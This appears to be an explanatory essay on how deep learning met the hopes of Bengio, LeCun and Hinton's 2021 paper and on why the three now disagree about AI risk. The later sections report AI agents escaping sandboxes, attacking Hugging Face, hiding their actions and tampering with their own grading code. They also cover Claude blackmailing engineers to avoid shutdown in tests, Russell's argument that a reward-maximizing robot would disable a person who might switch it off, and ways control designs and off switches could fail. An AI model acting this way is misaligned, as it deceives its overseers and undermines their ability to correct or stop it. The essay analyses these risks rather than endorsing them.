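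The point about checking is stronger because it applies to training as well as to proofs. R1 was trained on problems with known answers, and few business plans can be checked that way. Still, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton asked in their 2021 paper whether deep learning could handle system 2 tasks, and it clearly can in mathematics.

### Symbols or vectors?

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton hoped that networks would reach the aims of symbolic AI while working with vectors. Lean belongs to the symbolic tradition, but it was used to check the Riemann proof, and the ideas came from a person and a neural network. The Olympiad results of 2025 show that networks can also construct difficult proofs without Lean. Lean mainly provides certainty. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof,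 while several without one have been withdrawn.

Written reasoning also departs from the plan, though less obviously. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two numbers to get 408. It calculates with vectors, but at every step it writes a specific symbol and reads it again later. The text serves as the short-term memory that Hinton had wanted fast weights to provide.

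In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) at Meta took a small language model and fed its vectors back into it instead of words. On school mathematics problems it scored 34.1%, against 42.9% with written steps. On logic puzzles where it helps to keep several options open, it scored 97.0%, against 77.5% with written steps. So vectors have advantages for some kinds of reasoning, but the field still made a lot of progress using words.

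The forecast that neural networks would reach the aims of symbolic AI was right, and the hope that they would do so without its methods was partly right. Nobody had to write the rules of reasoning into the networks, but they reason in written symbols, and in mathematics a symbolic checker verifies the most trusted results.

### Unfamiliar cases

ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, comes close to measuring what Bengio had in mind. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need little knowledge, and the ones used for scoring are kept off the internet. The third version, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions, and scores depend on how many moves a system needs compared with people.

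| Version | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 (2020) | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o (2024) | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview (December 2024) | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 (2025) | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models at launch (March 2026) | under 1% |

Over four years, larger pretrained models raised scores on the first version of the benchmark by 5 points. Reasoning raised them by another 70, and o3 reached 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much computation per puzzle. Scores fell almost to zero on a new version, then recovered within a year. The designers aim each new version at the weaknesses of current models, which explains some of the fall. The launch scores for the games predate several generations of models, so they are weak evidence of how well the best models could do in December.

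*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google, looks for failures on easy questions instead. Its 544 questions are simple for people, and the researchers built them from ones that at least one model had answered wrongly. Of the 18 models they tested, the best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the five averaged 86%. Repetition alone explains part of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. But the lower figure is more useful to someone who relies on a model every day. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

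Models now generalize better and have also seen more, and it is difficult to separate the two effects. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of ARC's public practice puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, later gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids written as plain numbers, and the model referred to them by the colors that ARC assigns to those numbers, though nobody had told it about the colors. It had evidently met the format before. Yet each hidden puzzle has its own rule, so familiarity with the format can't by itself explain a score of 84.6%.

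Bengio was right that deep learning models struggle with unfamiliar situations. Making pretrained models larger barely improved their results on ARC, and even the best models of 2026 fail on small variations of easy questions. This weakness matters less than it did, partly because models are now trained on so much that fewer situations are unfamiliar to them.

### What became of the proposed designs

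The specific remedies in the 2021 paper had little to do with this. Capsules, Hinton's groups of units for recognizing objects from their parts, never became a standard component, and transformers took over much of computer vision without them. Fast weights did better. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) proved that they are mathematically equivalent to a form of attention that needs less computation, and some recent Chinese language models, including Kimi Linear, use layers descended from it. Modular networks are still used, but for a different purpose. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through a few small "expert" networks, using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. DeepSeek chose this design to save computation, whereas Bengio wanted modules that could recombine knowledge in new situations. An earlier study had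 already cast doubt on causal training objectives, which reward a network for relying on relationships that hold in every environment. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared 14 methods for coping with changed conditions, including a leading causal one, and found that none beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

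## Why did the three disagree about AI risk afterwards?

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton disagree about the dangers of AI partly because they disagree about how close it is to matching people. They also disagree about whether good engineering can keep a very capable machine under control, and LeCun had already taken a position on that in 2019.

### The argument before ChatGPT

The joint work shows no sign of a dispute over AI risk. In their 2021 paper, the three wrote about the future of deep learning but did not discuss losing control of it. LeCun had told his Phoenix audience in 2019 that human-level AI was not near, and Hinton later said that at the time he still thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more.

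Three months after the Phoenix lectures, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They wrote that people "dramatically overestimate" the threat of an accidental AI takeover, in a passage that Fortune quoted in 2023. They argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do, and that people link the two because intelligence helped individuals among our primate ancestors to dominate others.

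Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected in a Facebook discussion that autumn that a machine could harm people without a drive to dominate. In his example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and 0 otherwise, and a person nearby has a 1% chance of switching it off on the way. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables the person first. A machine that maximizes reward will therefore disable the person, even without anger or a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

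Bengio joined the discussion and asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point. LeCun said that only a foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that designers could add more as new problems appeared. In the coffee example, a penalty of 0.02 for disabling anyone would be enough to prevent that, but the robot would still gain by locking the person out of the kitchen, because a penalty covers only what the designer thought of. Russell added that real companies had already chosen bad goals, such as maximizing clicks on social media. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing that, and Russell took this as proof that the first goal had been wrong.

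### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, according to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese article about his recent warnings. He has since joked that he was also getting old and wanted to watch more Netflix.

Hinton changed his mind partly because of his own research. At Google he had been studying how to run neural networks on low-power analogue hardware, which works more like a brain. Early in 2023 he concluded that digital networks have an important advantage over brains. If 1,000 identical copies of a network each read different documents, a computer can average the resulting changes to their connections, and every copy then benefits from what all 1,000 have read. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which carry perhaps a hundred bits each. One round of averaging across a trillion connections can pass on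 billions of bits or more.

Hinton was also struck that chatbots with about a trillion connections knew far more facts than any person, although a human brain has about 100 trillion. One complaint in the 2021 paper was that networks need many more examples than people do, but that matters less if thousands of copies can study the examples at the same time.

For Bengio, the turning point was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that he could no longer hide behind the thought that serious risks were far in the future. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reported that he felt "desperate" at first because he had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. Bengio also said that he had avoided the subject for years because it threatened his view of himself and his work, until he began to wonder whether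 his children would have a future. He thinks people at AI companies are now avoiding it in the same way. That may explain why they ignore the argument for serious risk, but it isn't evidence that the argument is correct.

On 30 May 2023, Fortune reported, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign. He said at the time that he favoured regulating products but saw no point in regulating research, because slowing research would also reduce the knowledge needed to make AI safer.

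The three have given timing estimates that are harder to compare than they look, because they are for different events. "Superintelligence" here means AI far more capable than people.

| When | Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | Hinton | AI more intelligent than people | 30 to 50 years or more |
| May 2023 | Hinton | AI more intelligent than people | 5 to 20 years |
| Mid-2023 | Bengio | AI at or above human level | 5 to 20 years |
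| October 2024 | LeCun | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer |
| September 2026 | Hinton | A possible catastrophe | 10 years or less |
| November 2026 | Hinton | Superintelligence | Perhaps within a few years |

By 2024, LeCun's range for the arrival of human-level AI overlapped with the ranges that had alarmed Bengio and Hinton. He stressed that it could take far longer, since progress in AI is usually slower than people expect. But he thought it might arrive within ten years and still wasn't worried, so he must have had some other reason for being calm.

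### How likely is a catastrophe?

Hinton has changed his estimates of probability much less than his estimates of timing. He first put the chance of a catastrophe at about 10% in 2023 and raised the figure a year later. In October 2026, he told the *Guardian* it was 10% to 20%.

On 9 September the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. He answered, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that in the same interview he said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps 10 or fewer.

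The same probability over a shorter period is a more alarming forecast. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, while the same risk over 10 years is about 1.05% a year, three times as much. Hinton probably doesn't mean the number so exactly. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September that the figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). So Huang is right that the number isn't based on a calculation, but Hinton's conclusion follows even if the risk is only a few percent.

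Hinton's shorter deadlines deserve more suspicion. On the American television programme *Firing Line* in November, he said that he now expected superintelligence within perhaps a few years because worried insiders at the big technology companies had told him so, according to 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview. Insiders are worth listening to because they see unreleased models, but their beliefs are second-hand evidence for everyone else. Hinton has also been badly wrong about a short deadline before, when he predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years.

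Bengio avoids putting a figure on the risk, but he told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of everyone dying would be unacceptable to him. LeCun said in an interview with *Fortune* on 1 October that he doesn't worry about human extinction "at all", according to a summary in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). LeCun blamed effective altruism, a movement whose followers often work on AI safety, for "paranoia" inside the AI companies, and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded".

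### Two accounts of the same break-in

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their task was to work out how to exploit a software flaw. Hundreds of agents took part in a coordinated attack and tried to hide what they had done from the researchers, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026).

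On *Firing Line*, Hinton described agents that wanted the reward without doing the work, so they tried to cheat by reaching and changing the code that assessed their performance. LeCun had told *Fortune* that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

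The two accounts are more similar than they seem. Hinton's main fear is also that AI will do what people ask by means they never wanted. He gave the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately clever one might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really clever one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. But understanding the intention doesn't guarantee caring about it, and Hinton thinks that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people because that is how to get things done. A machine can therefore seek power as a step towards some other goal, which is Russell's coffee argument again and answers the point about horns.

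LeCun's answer is to build a better sandbox, which is surely right for today's agents. On 13 October, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, which is much the same thing that LeCun said was missing. The disagreement is over how long containment would work. Hinton expects much smarter systems to find a way out of any controls. He doesn't trust an off switch either, because a person has to be in charge of it. AI is already about as good as people at persuasion, so a superintelligence could talk that person out of using the switch.

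### Do they disagree about what AI can do?

One explanation is that the three disagree about how many of the weaknesses they listed in 2021 have been overcome. LeCun often argues as if this were the main issue. In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current systems aren't clever enough to control humanity. He said that outside mathematics and software, they mostly reproduce existing human knowledge (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He wants entirely new systems that can predict what will happen in the physical world, which AMI Labs is trying to build.

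The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November did not change LeCun's mind. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. Imperatrice (2026) reported in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* that LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is an odd kind of superintelligence. Waymo's cars do drive, so his remark applies only to general-purpose models, none of which has learned to drive the way a teenager does.

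That is a fair point about intelligence but a weak one about danger, because a machine that can't drive may still be able to do great harm. Hinton told the BBC that AI could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", or through cyberattacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to understand falling pens or traffic.

LeCun has a better argument from the pace of progress. He said in Seoul that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear and take over. If he's right, people will see failures while they are still small and can correct them, as they can with leaky sandboxes. Hinton replies that AI has begun to speed up its own development. He pointed out on *Firing Line* that AI now writes almost all the code at Anthropic, and he told Channel 4 News that systems able to develop their successors without human help are close (Kennedy,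 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). Writing code is only part of research, so this doesn't prove that a sudden jump is coming, but it does make LeCun seem too confident that one can't happen.

Disagreement about AI's capabilities explains well when their public positions on AI risk diverged. Hinton and Bengio both knew the argument that AI could be dangerous before 2023, but they took it up in public only after language models surprised them. LeCun was less impressed by those models and did not change his position.

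Differing views of AI's capability don't fully explain the disagreement. In 2019 all three thought human-level AI was a long way off, yet LeCun already rejected Russell's argument for reasons unrelated to capability. Bengio's later change of view fits the explanation even less well. In January 2026 he told Goldman that the abilities of AI agents had grown "in an exponential way", but also that he had become more optimistic "by a big margin". If his fear had depended only on how capable AI was, it should have grown.

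### Do they disagree about control?

Bengio became more optimistic because he thinks he has found a safer design. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing this design, which he calls Scientist AI. He believes both main stages of today's training give models goals nobody chose. Pretraining teaches them to imitate people, including people's wish to stay alive, and reinforcement learning teaches them to please whoever gives the reward. Anthropic's tests offer some support. In artificial scenarios, its Claude model sometimes tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, although nobody had programmed it to preserve itself.

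This weakens LeCun's answer to Russell. In 2019 he assumed that a designer writes the machine's objective and can add safeguards to it. But language model developers choose the data and the rewards, then have to find out what goals, if any, the model has acquired.

A Scientist AI would learn to estimate what is true, whereas a language model learns to predict what someone would write next. The Scientist AI's training text would present some statements as facts, such as proofs, the outputs of computer programs and scientific measurements. The rest would appear only as reports that somebody said something, and the model would have to find the best explanation for why they said it. If a thousand people write that the Earth is flat, it should conclude that they hold a false belief. It would answer questions with a probability and a measure of how far to trust it. Bengio compares it to a weather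 model, which makes predictions without preferring any outcome.

Such a predictor could first serve as a guard for ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the chance that the action causes harm, and software would block it if the chance was too high. The limit has to be very strict for an agent that takes many actions. If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, a million actions just under it would cause about 100 harmful events.

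LeCun wants to build control into the design too, but with goals at the centre. In *Safety vs Innovation?*, written after a discussion with both men in February 2026, Daou (2026), who directs the ethics organization Globethics, described LeCun's "objective-driven AI" as an attempt to put safety directly into the architecture. LeCun had set out the basic design in 2022. The machine uses a world model to predict the result of each possible plan, then picks the plan with the lowest cost:

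cost = distance from the goal + penalties for breaking safety rules

One penalty for a kitchen robot might rise steeply whenever its arm moves a knife quickly near a person. The robot calculates its penalties every time it plans, so the rules apply to new situations as well as to those in its training data.

The weak point is the world model. Suppose it wrongly rates one dangerous plan in 10,000 as safe, and the planner evaluates a million dangerous plans that would reach the goal more efficiently than any safe one. About 100 of them will avoid the penalties, and the planner will choose one. A more powerful planner evaluates more plans, so it finds more of these mistakes. A mild version of this problem occurs in LeCun's own research, where planners can drift into situations where their predictions are poor.

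Bengio originally proposed leaving goals out of the core model altogether, but customers want agents that get things done. By April 2026 he had extended the design so that people could use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and build an agent from those estimates. This looks a good deal like LeCun's planner. In both designs, a model predicts what will happen, people supply the goal, and a safety test applies to each action. Bengio's version should be more cautious when the model is unsure, provided its uncertainty estimates are good.

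Bengio says he has mathematical guarantees that a system like Scientist AI would not do harm "of its own accord". He had not yet published the mathematics when he spoke to Wiblin, and such guarantees hold only if training meets their conditions. Critics also doubt that Scientist AI can arrive in time. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio replies that the design can use ordinary transformers and most of the same data. He adds that it might reason better, because models that learn causal relationships should handle unfamiliar situations better. He hoped for the same in Heidelberg in 2019, but the causal training methods researchers have tested since then have brought little improvement.

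Hinton doesn't expect any design to keep people in control of AI. He thinks people should instead try to make AI care about them, as a mother cares about her far less intelligent baby. When he proposed this in August 2025, LeCun called it a simplified version of what he himself had proposed, and suggested submission to humans and empathy as two of the built-in rules. But a mother doesn't submit to her baby, and Hinton's proposal matters most if submission has failed. It also conflicts with Bengio's plan to avoid giving AI goals of its own, because a lasting urge to protect people is such a goal. Hinton admits that very few people have studied how to create that urge.

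Disagreement about control, unlike disagreement about capabilities, explains LeCun's position in 2019, Bengio's new optimism, and the different lessons that Hinton and LeCun drew from the same break-in. LeCun treats safety as ordinary engineering and said in Seoul that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Bengio calls such repairs a game of cat and mouse, which gets harder when models can detect tests. His most urgent request to AI companies is not to let systems they can't trust design the next generation.

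Bengio is still worried about the future, despite his confidence in a technical fix. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was now probably a greater danger than accidental loss of control, because an honest and obedient AI would work just as well for a dictator. He wants a coalition of countries to develop advanced AI together, agree not to use it to dominate others and share the benefits. In November, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* quoted a warning as bleak as any he had given before he found his solution.
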